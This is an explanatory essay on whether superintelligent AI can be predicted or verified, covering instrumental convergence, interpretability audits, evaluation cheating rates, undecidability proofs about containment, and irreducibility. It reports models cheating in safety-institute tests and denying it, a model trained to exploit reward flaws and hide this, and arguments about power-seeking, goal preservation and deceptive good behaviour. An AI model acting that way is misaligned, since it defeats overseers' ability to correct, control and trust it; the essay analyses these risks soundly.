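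Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no alternative has a higher expected value.

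Bostrom thinks we may foresee that a superintelligence will seek resources, but not how it will get them, since it could find methods that would never occur to us and might even exploit undiscovered physics. Yudkowsky and Soares are a little bolder. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on their book's website, they expect a superintelligence to prefer fast plans to slow ones, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. For the same reason, they expect it to prefer plans that leave few decisions to anyone else.

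Step 2 also has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It shows that optimal agents tend to seek power because of symmetries in many of the simplified environments researchers use to study decisions. Here, an optimal agent "tends to" take an action if that action is best for most of the goals the agent could have. The theory covers ideal decision-makers, and the paper leaves extending it to trained systems for future work.

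### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow's main objection is to step 4. He admits that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and would probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind or stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap in the case for catastrophe. He thinks this case needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading arguments establishes. Showing that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent would seek it whatever the consequences.

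Defenders often reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about some costs, such as a dislike of dishonest work. But much of the cost of getting rich is time taken from other projects, and an agent that can earn a fortune in a minute loses only that minute, whatever its other projects are.

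Gallow then examines the prediction formally, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assumes that we know nothing about her desires, and represents this by assigning a random value to every possible course of history, which includes Sia's own actions. If she makes a single choice between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to acquire vast resources and the other is to dance the Macarena.

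He does find three biases in more complicated decisions. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can later choose between prizes A and B, but if she changes them she will certainly choose A. There are three possible outcomes, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be the one she values most, she has a two in three chance of keeping her desires. The third bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. If someone offers Sia ten prizes one at a time and she can accept only one, she takes the first only if she wants it more than all the others, so she waits nine times out of ten.

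These biases are not the same as the goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow uses an example to distinguish a preference for later choices from a preference for survival. Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. A Sia with random desires will probably play roulette because it leads to more choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

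Gallow's result depends largely on how he assigns desires. Because he gives each history its own random value, Sia's attitude to earning money and then buying a telescope is independent of her attitude to getting the same telescope as a gift. But money is useful because it is one of several ways to get the same thing. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is indifferent between all histories that contain the same number, and a random draw will almost never produce such an agent. Gallow reasonably argues that we should not assume an agent is indifferent to the means it uses. A machine that loves calculating the digits of pi might hate to pause, even to build a faster computer. Which assumption fits real systems better depends on the kind of goals training produces, and Gallow concludes that this calls for empirical work.

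*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Someone who stops wanting to write a novel isn't failing to pursue her goals, because writing it is no longer one of them. This is a fair point about whether she is irrational, but it has less force as a prediction of what she would do. If someone offers her a pill that would remove her ambition, she has to decide while she still wants to write the novel, and taking the pill would make her less likely to write it. An agent that plans ahead would probably refuse to have its goals changed for the same reason.

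### When power is worth having

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the idea that Gallow and Thorstad attack. The agents he considers also have random goals, but they care only about the final outcome. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes.

He shows that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get there. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power comes close to doing this. Survival does too, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

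However, most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no single ranking by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof works with as few as three possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves a 50 percent chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 percent, which leaves 20 percent for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes prefers the first position, because it is certain to get one of them there, compared with an 80 percent chance in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, because its chance is 60 percent there and 50 percent in the first. To predict the choice, we therefore need to know how many of the outcomes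 would satisfy the agent.

This matters less as the power on offer grows. An agent that cares only about outcomes could do no better than complete power, which would let it bring about any outcome it liked, and almost complete power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than one surrounded by strong rivals. For an agent with strong rivals, seeking power is dangerous and may rule out other things it wants, such as a quiet life. So a forecast that a superintelligence will seek power depends partly on the separate question of whether it would win.

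One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by asking. They all have complete power over the pizza at the same time. He expects conflict when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Extreme or moderate?

Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, asks what it means to say that resources "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that they make success more likely, but *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* shows that it is hard to say more likely than what. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will certainly get a job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean. Artie writes to the head, but would otherwise have written to the dean. Writing to the head therefore doesn't improve his chances, yet it obviously promotes his goal. Sharadin's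 solution is to always name the alternative. Writing to the head promotes the goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn Artie down, but not compared with writing to the dean.

Sharadin then applies this to Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligence a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim is plausible if the alternative is having no resources. But it is dangerous only if those are the only two options, and people could prevent that by making moderate amounts easy to get. If the alternative is a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming if true, but Sharadin thinks it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

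One reply, suggested by Bostrom's paperclip counter, is that an agent that wants to make success as likely as possible can nearly always find some use for more resources, even if they improve its chances by only one in a billion. For example, the price of gum may have gone up, and a million dollars would cover any increase. But such a weak reason is easily outweighed. Anyone who stopped to seize the world's money before buying gum would get the gum much later and might well end up in prison. Sharadin suspects that reasons to acquire more resources are usually very weak.

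The prediction works best for agents that keep maximising, have goals with no natural limit and can acquire resources easily. A system that settles for a good enough result may stop after counting its 32 paperclips once. But many goals people would want to give a superintelligence have no such limit, such as making as much profit or curing as much disease as possible.

### Calling it unpredictable and predicting disaster

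Critics can accuse people who fear superintelligence of inconsistency for saying that nobody can predict what such a system will do while predicting that it will kill us.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence's actions are hard to predict but its success is not. This is Vingean uncertainty again, and it removes the contradiction, but by itself it implies nothing about disaster. We can predict Stockfish's success because we know it is trying to win at chess. A forecast of disaster needs either evidence that a particular system has a harmful goal or a reason to think that nearly all the goals it might have would be harmful to pursue. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* describes Vingean uncertainty as applying to agents with "precisely known goals", and presents convergence as a caveat to it.

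The maze with ten forks and 1,024 routes shows how the second kind of reason could work. Suppose somebody enters to look for a treasure. You don't know which route leads to it, so you can't predict where they will end up. But if there is a flower bed between the entrance and the first fork, you can be sure they will trample it, because every route crosses it. If the flower bed is instead on one of the paths just after the eighth fork, only four routes cross it, so you should expect it to survive.

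Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that a superintelligence would harm humanity in pursuing almost any goal. Gallow doubts that different goals require much the same steps, Sharadin thinks many goals take only a few steps to achieve, and Tarsney's results suggest that the steps overlap most for an agent that could get nearly everything it wanted. A superintelligence might also care about people and take a less direct way to its goal to avoid harming them. If training makes such concern even moderately likely, we can't treat all goals as equally probable.

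The strongest claim about prediction is that no institution could foresee anything about a superintelligence's actions or their results. Anyone who holds this view would be inconsistent to say that a superintelligence will probably cause extinction. They can say only that nobody can rule extinction out, which may still be a good reason not to build one. They also have no grounds for expecting one to cure cancer.

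### Looking for goals inside the network

A trained neural network consists of billions of numbers, and for a long time researchers could say little about what any group of them did. Interpretability researchers try to identify patterns of activity inside a network that represent particular concepts, then test whether they are right by changing the patterns and observing the effects. If people could recognise a network's goals this way, they would not have to guess them from the designers' intentions or general arguments.

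*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a small example of finding a model's plan before the model carried it out. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with the words "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active inside it, and it went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which showed that the plan affected what it wrote. But they report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A planned rhyme is also an instrumental goal at most, and knowing it does not tell us what, if anything, the model wants for its own sake.

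Another Anthropic project, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, came closer to looking for a final goal. The researchers had a model read invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting flaws it had not been trained to exploit. They also trained it not to admit this.

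Four teams that did not know about the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine the network's internals and its training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, because it shows that people can sometimes discover a system's goal when conversation does not reveal it. But the successful teams combined several methods, so interpretability alone does not explain their success. They also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise and could search the training data for clues. If a system picked up a goal nobody intended, its training data might contain no documents describing that goal, and a superintelligence might represent its goals through concepts that people do not have.

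### Measuring what present models do

People can count how often a system does something even if they don't know its goals. Similarly, insurers can estimate quite well how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones.

Testers have begun to collect similar figures on how often AI agents cheat. If one model cheats in 1 percent of test runs and another in 60 percent, someone choosing between them can learn much from those figures, even without being able to predict what either model will do in the next run.

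*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the British government's testing institute, AISI, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system by an intended route and under clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of tests used workarounds or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1 percent of the time. If that rate holds and the runs are independent, GPT-5.4 should do so in about 141 of its next 1,000 runs, with a roughly 95 percent chance that the number falls between 119 and 163.

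CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers attribute it to how developers train their models. If so, forecasters cannot predict a future system's honesty from its capability alone. The models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. Observing a system's conduct is therefore more reliable than asking the system about it.

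A measured rate of misbehaviour applies only to situations like those tested. Even in those situations, tests can't easily rule out very rare misbehaviour. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. To show the same for one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs. Runs in a simulated office, however many there are, also can't show how the system would behave if it had a real chance to take control of a country, because none of them includes that chance.

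People are also not very good at judging from a few examples what a model will do elsewhere. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing whether one question had been answered correctly and then judging how likely a correct answer to another was. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had made people overconfident. Although the models are now old, people still generalise in the same ways, and the study suggests that a system's growing competence can make people worse at predicting its errors.

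### When good behaviour stops being evidence

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt even a perfect record of cooperation. A system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi will cooperate with people as long as that produces the most digits. If it later reaches a situation where destroying humanity would produce more, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Until then, it could behave just like a system that cares about us.

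The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this argument to one made by sceptical theists in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that there is probably no good and all-powerful God, because much suffering seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so our failure to see a purpose is no evidence that there isn't one. In Danaher's view, Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligence might have hidden reasons for behaving well, so its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe.

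Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. If God may have unknown reasons for permitting anything, God may also have unknown reasons for deceiving believers, who can then no longer trust what they take to be revelation. Danaher thinks that the corresponding view of AI has similarly drastic effects on what people can believe and do. In his view, readers can either treat this as a sign that the argument for doom is mistaken, or accept it and conclude that building a superintelligence is even more dangerous than they had thought, since nobody could ever learn from experience that one was safe. He suggests that the debate needs clearer standards for how much weight to give mere possibilities.

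This weakens arguments on both sides. Optimists cannot rely on years of helpful service alone, because those years may not include any occasion when the system would have gained from betrayal. But pessimists who become more worried when a model cheats must be at least slightly reassured when it does not. If a safe system and a dangerous one were equally likely to pass a test, they would also be equally likely to fail it, and failure would not be evidence of danger.

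How much passed tests should reassure an inspector depends on which dangers the inspector has in mind. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a system is harmless, a 15 percent chance that it has a crude fault that shows up in one test out of 100, and a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous but will behave well in every test. The system then passes 1,000 tests. A system with the crude fault had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of doing that, so the inspector can practically rule out that fault. The chance that the system is harmless rises to about 94 percent, and the chance that it is dangerous but well behaved rises to about 6 percent. Another million tests of the same sort would not change these figures, because both kinds of system would pass them all. To tell the two apart, the inspector needs evidence that one kind is more likely to produce than the other, for instance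 from inside the network or from the way it was trained.

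## What computability theory proves about prediction

Tests can't reveal everything a system will do, because nobody can run infinitely many of them. An inspector who could work out everything a system will do by reading its program would not need tests. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can calculate, rules out one kind of inspector. Several writers conclude from this that nobody could ever establish whether a superintelligence is safe.

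### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, mathematicians have long asked whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can try the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. Knowing whether this program ever stops would answer the question.

The halting problem is to find a single method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop later.

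Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an engineer had a program called Halts that always gave the right answer. She could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input and uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When she gives Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, so Halts cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that must state, for every book, whether the author will write a sequel, since an author who has read the entry can always make it false.

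The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases. Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that adds two numbers will obviously stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem proves that a property is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it, and if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

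### A program that calculates and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's result to safety. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that examines a program R and its input D, which may describe the whole state of the world. The checker returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A controller then blocks the harmful programs and lets all the others run. Their proof that no checker can always be right has five steps:

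1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs for ever.
4. If Harm were always right, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker exists.

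The proof is correct, but HaltHarm is not intelligent. Someone could write it on a home computer from the 1980s, with deleting a file as the harmful action. The theorem therefore also applies to spreadsheets and video games, which people use every day without a universal checker. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in a missile launch, yet people are rightly confident that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter.

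To connect HaltHarm with superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and that its programming language must contain at least one harmful operation. They argue that no narrower machine could help with problems as hard as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

But a machine that can run any program will not necessarily do harm when the program ends. A web browser runs whatever programs websites send it, and those programs can perform any calculation. The browser's designers try to stop them from deleting your files by providing no command for it. If the designers succeed, no page will delete your files, and they can know this without solving the halting problem. The proof covers a superintelligence only if some inputs would make it finish an arbitrary calculation and then do harm. A superintelligence could do harm in far more ways than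 a web page, perhaps just by putting words on a screen. That makes harm hard to define and block, but this difficulty is separate from undecidability.

Alfonseca and colleagues also hold the controller to a strict standard, since it has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious controller could block everything that it cannot prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, although the theorem guarantees that it would sometimes block a harmless one. Their conclusion that people would have to accept some errors, however few, still holds, but all of those errors could be false alarms. The controller's practical value would depend on how much useful work the false alarms prevented, since a controller that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but would allow no useful work.

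### One program or all programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied the following month. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no method can predict the behaviour of all programs, but engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers have even proved that an operating system meets its specification.

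This reply needs qualifying, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program and only its input varies. There is therefore at least one program for which no method can determine, for every input, whether it will do harm. CSER's better answer is that designers need not build such a program. They could engineer an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and a sensible system would in any case choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume, but its operators can still limit how long each program runs and what it can affect. CSER still considers the unintended consequences of complex programs a serious source of risk, and does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict.

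It can be very hard to prove whether a particular program will ever stop. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 Turing machines with only five internal states each. In 2020, researchers believed these machines would never stop but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled the last of the five-state machines in 2024. For each number of states, some method gives all the right answers, but no single method works for every number, so the methods have to become more and more complex as the number of states grows.

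Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, while many traits also depend on how the program computes it. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, however good its answers were. Similarly, two programs might produce exactly the same output, but only one of them might write a secret to its memory and then erase it, revealing the secret to anyone watching the memory. Rice's theorem therefore does not show that intelligence or containment is undecidable when these traits are defined partly by how a program runs.

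Fox grants that harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it depends only on output, so Rice's theorem covers it. A trait that the theorem does not cover can still be undecidable for other reasons. For instance, "stops on every input and has an even number of lines" depends partly on the program's text. But adding a blank line makes an odd number of lines even without changing what the program does, so a method for recognising this trait could also be used to identify the programs that stop on every input, which no method can do.

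A time limit makes much more difference. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever carry out a harmful command. But you can find out whether a program will do so within its first trillion steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that long and watching. A guarantee with a time limit might be enough for people if it lasted a thousand years.

### Machines built to halt

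Melo and colleagues use a similar idea, first proposed in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They recommend building AI systems that are certain to stop. A neural network that processes its input once always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and someone could in principle check the output for each one. This would be hopeless in practice, because a 40-character message takes up about 320 bits, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶ inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

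They therefore suggest a filter, a second program called the judge that examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that is certain to stop. An AI agent might never stop, because it runs a network repeatedly in a loop, but its designers can add a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

Melo and colleagues claim that a machine's safety becomes decidable if the machine stops, not that stopping makes it safe. They also admit that the judge would be hard to write. A calculation that ends within a second can produce a letter whose effects last for years, and the judge would have to predict those effects.

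In a sense, their solution removes a problem that no real machine has, because every physical computer has a finite memory and so can be in only a finite number of states. Without outside input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. An inspector with enough time and a much larger computer could find out which. The practical obstacle is the amount of calculation. This can be just as prohibitive as undecidability, but better methods and faster computers can sometimes reduce it.

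### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that alignment remains unverifiable even if machines are finite. The paper accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though it may be infeasible, but argues that a guarantee must cover whatever the system may turn into. It cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether the statement is true of all finite structures. From this, the paper infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

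"All possible" here includes hardware of every size. If size is limited, for example to a computer made from all the matter on Earth, the number of cases is finite again and the problem is decidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also rules out only a general method for all statements, so people can still prove particular ones, such as that every finite queue has a last person.

The more original part of the paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status when the rule changes the program, and argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

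Rice's theorem applies only if the result of a modification depends on what the program computes, not on its code. The paper assumes this, but it is not true of ordinary machine learning. Two neural networks with different weights can give identical outputs for every input, and the same further training step can then change their behaviour differently.

The paper also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Designers would try to find a rule that never does this. For example, a chess program could rewrite its strategy every night but pass each move through a fixed filter that allows only legal moves. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a single proof about the filter would guarantee that it never plays an illegal move. The paper acknowledges that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, although this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve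 itself.

Even if we grant both assumptions, the paper's own example shows that the conclusion about systems known to be safe does not follow. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every number entered. The modification makes the program answer only when the number is 0 and run for ever otherwise. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so predicting the effect of the change is trivial. No algorithm can determine which programs were safe to begin with, but Rice's theorem already implied that.

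The conclusion is true of some systems. Suppose a harmless system will run a program T on an input I and, if T stops, rewrite itself to do harm. No general method can predict, for every T and I, whether such a system will stay harmless. The construction is the same as in HaltHarm, and the result is a reason not to build systems that decide how to change themselves in this way.

The paper also argues that a verifier can examine only a finite number of a system's responses, so the system could misbehave in all the others. This is true of testing, but a verifier can also read the code. For example, someone can read a program that doubles whole numbers and prove that its output will always be even, without running it.

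### A limit on every verifier

Turing's theorem limits all algorithms, whoever invents them. Fox argues that no intelligent machine could get round it, because a machine is a physical object and, as far as anyone knows, a Turing machine could simulate any physical process, given enough time. That claim about simulation is a well-supported hypothesis about physics, not a mathematical theorem. If it is correct, a superintelligence could not write the Harm checker either. It could not even determine, for every program, whether that program would stop.

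The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would outclass humans. Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot predict a smarter agent depends on a difference in ability, whereas the limit set by the halting problem applies whatever an agent's ability. If undecidability were enough to make a superintelligence unpredictable to us, it would also make us unpredictable to a superintelligence, because people can run programs too. Turing observed that a person with paper, a pencil and an eraser can follow any program. A superintelligence might well settle many more cases than people can, but the theorem provides no way to estimate how many more. It does show that no AI, however advanced, could infallibly check every program for safety.

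Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability and related results. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they argue that sufficiently general AI systems will inevitably be misaligned, that is, will fail to act in accordance with human values. They recommend relying on varied AI agents to keep one another in check. But undecidability alone does not make misalignment inevitable, since a system can be aligned even if no general method could identify it as aligned. Their experiments, in which chatbots tried to change each other's opinions in ten ethical debates, do not test the mathematical claim.

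*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes more cautiously that results like Turing's rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. Even this is too broad if it means that no system can have a guarantee, because people can prove exact statements about particular systems if they can define what they want to guarantee.

### Complex sequences need complex predictors

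A theorem by Shane Legg is closer to Vinge's Principle, because it compares a predictor with the thing it predicts. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is given the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so 010101… has very low complexity. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of roughly n or more.

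The proof uses a program that resembles Contrary. Take any predictor p, and write a program that contains a copy of p and always produces the digit that p does not expect:

xₖ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁ … xₖ).

The predictor p gets every digit of this sequence wrong. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a few instructions for reversing each guess. If those instructions have length c, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then this sequence must have complexity greater than n, because p fails on it. K(p) + c must therefore be greater than n. The same argument applies if p gives probabilities instead of definite guesses, since the program can output whichever digit p assigns the lower probability.

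An opponent with a copy of your forecasting method can therefore always surprise you when it has two options. A superintelligence that understood people very well might do this to them. But a program made of the superintelligence's own forecasting method and a few extra instructions would surprise it every time, even if the person who added those instructions were far less intelligent.

Complexity in this theorem is also not the same as intelligence. A list of a million random digits is complex but can't do anything, while a short program may be very capable if it has enough time to run. The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, but people who wanted to predict a superintelligence would only have to predict one system. Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some individual sequences of any complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn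 a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with only 0s.

Legg describes a short program that can learn to predict any sequence whose digits do not take too long to generate. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have reproduced all the digits so far and uses the first of them to predict the next digit. This works for any sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. An agent that has to act at a steady pace would easily meet that condition, at least if its surroundings did too. So in principle, a simple predictor could learn to predict such an agent.

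The method is useless in practice because, after only 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. It could also make many mistakes before it stopped making them, and with a superintelligence even one mistake might do too much harm. The real obstacles are therefore speed and the harm errors could do, as they were when a patient clerk tried to work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand.

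### Predicting the large scale

Some calculations have a shortcut. For example, you can use a formula to find the balance of a savings account after 100 years without working through each year. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million. If a superintelligence's thinking were irreducible, nobody could work out its exact decisions without doing an equivalent amount of calculation.

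Irreducibility does not require intelligence either. Wolfram studied cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. All the cells change together at each step, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of them, Rule 110, fits on one line but can carry out any computation that any computer can, which makes it irreducible.

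Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, investigated whether people could predict such systems if they accepted less detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and represented each block by one coarse cell. Then they looked for a rule for the coarse cells that would always match N steps of the original rule in one step. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules.

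Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which was 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell remains 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. An unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one coarse cell at each end in every coarse step. A run of 21 coarse cells vanishes after 11 coarse steps, or 33 original steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row.

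This is less conclusive than it sounds, because nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility. The only predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial, because it relies on the fact that the pattern 01010 may be present at the start but can never appear later. Still, this forecast has the form of a safety guarantee. Although rule 110 can perform any computation, anyone can confirm the forecast by checking the 128 arrangements of seven cells that might have produced the pattern.

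They also built an irreducible system with a less trivial predictable part, in which each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict because the letters have no effect on them. Similarly, you might be able to predict which train a novelist will take home without being able to predict the next sentence of the novel.

Every attempt failed on the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. So a forecaster can't assume that every complex system has a simple description at a larger scale, let alone one that covers what people care about.

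The result of a chess game is also a coarse description, since it leaves out the moves. Vingean uncertainty is therefore another case in which a coarse description is easier to predict than the detail. But unlike a cellular automaton, a superintelligence could find out which results people were monitoring, keep those as expected and change everything else.

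## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

People can sometimes predict a result without understanding how it will happen. But anyone who must approve a superintelligence's plan before it acts will want to understand the plan, and some writers doubt that humans could.

### An air conditioner in the tenth century

In strong uncontainability, an agent wins by means that people would not recognise as effective beforehand. Arbital illustrates this with a tenth-century observer who wants to cool a house. She might think of leading water from a stream through the rooms, and she would see the point if somebody else suggested it. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate at low pressure indoors, which absorbs heat, and then compresses the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside and gives off the heat there. Even if she drew the exact plans by accident, she would have no reason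 to expect the machine to cool anything, because she does not know that compressing a gas heats it or that electricity can drive a motor.

The example supports the claim that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre us. A hostile agent's ability to explain its strategy is of little use to its opponents, because the agent won't explain it and they wouldn't have time to learn the physics during a battle.

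The example gives much less support to the claim that humans could not understand a superintelligence. The observer's brain was as good as a modern engineer's, but she lacked a thousand years of other people's discoveries. A patient teacher could have taught her the physics in a few weeks, and if the teacher had switched the machine on, she would have known that it worked before she knew why.

Defenders of the strong thesis can argue that if accumulated knowledge alone can make a strategy unrecognisable, a system that makes discoveries much faster than people could soon have such strategies. They can add that it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. That seems right, although the amount left to learn varies by field. Chemists, for example, already know enough to be sure that no chemical reaction will turn lead into gold.

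### Missing, too long or out of reach

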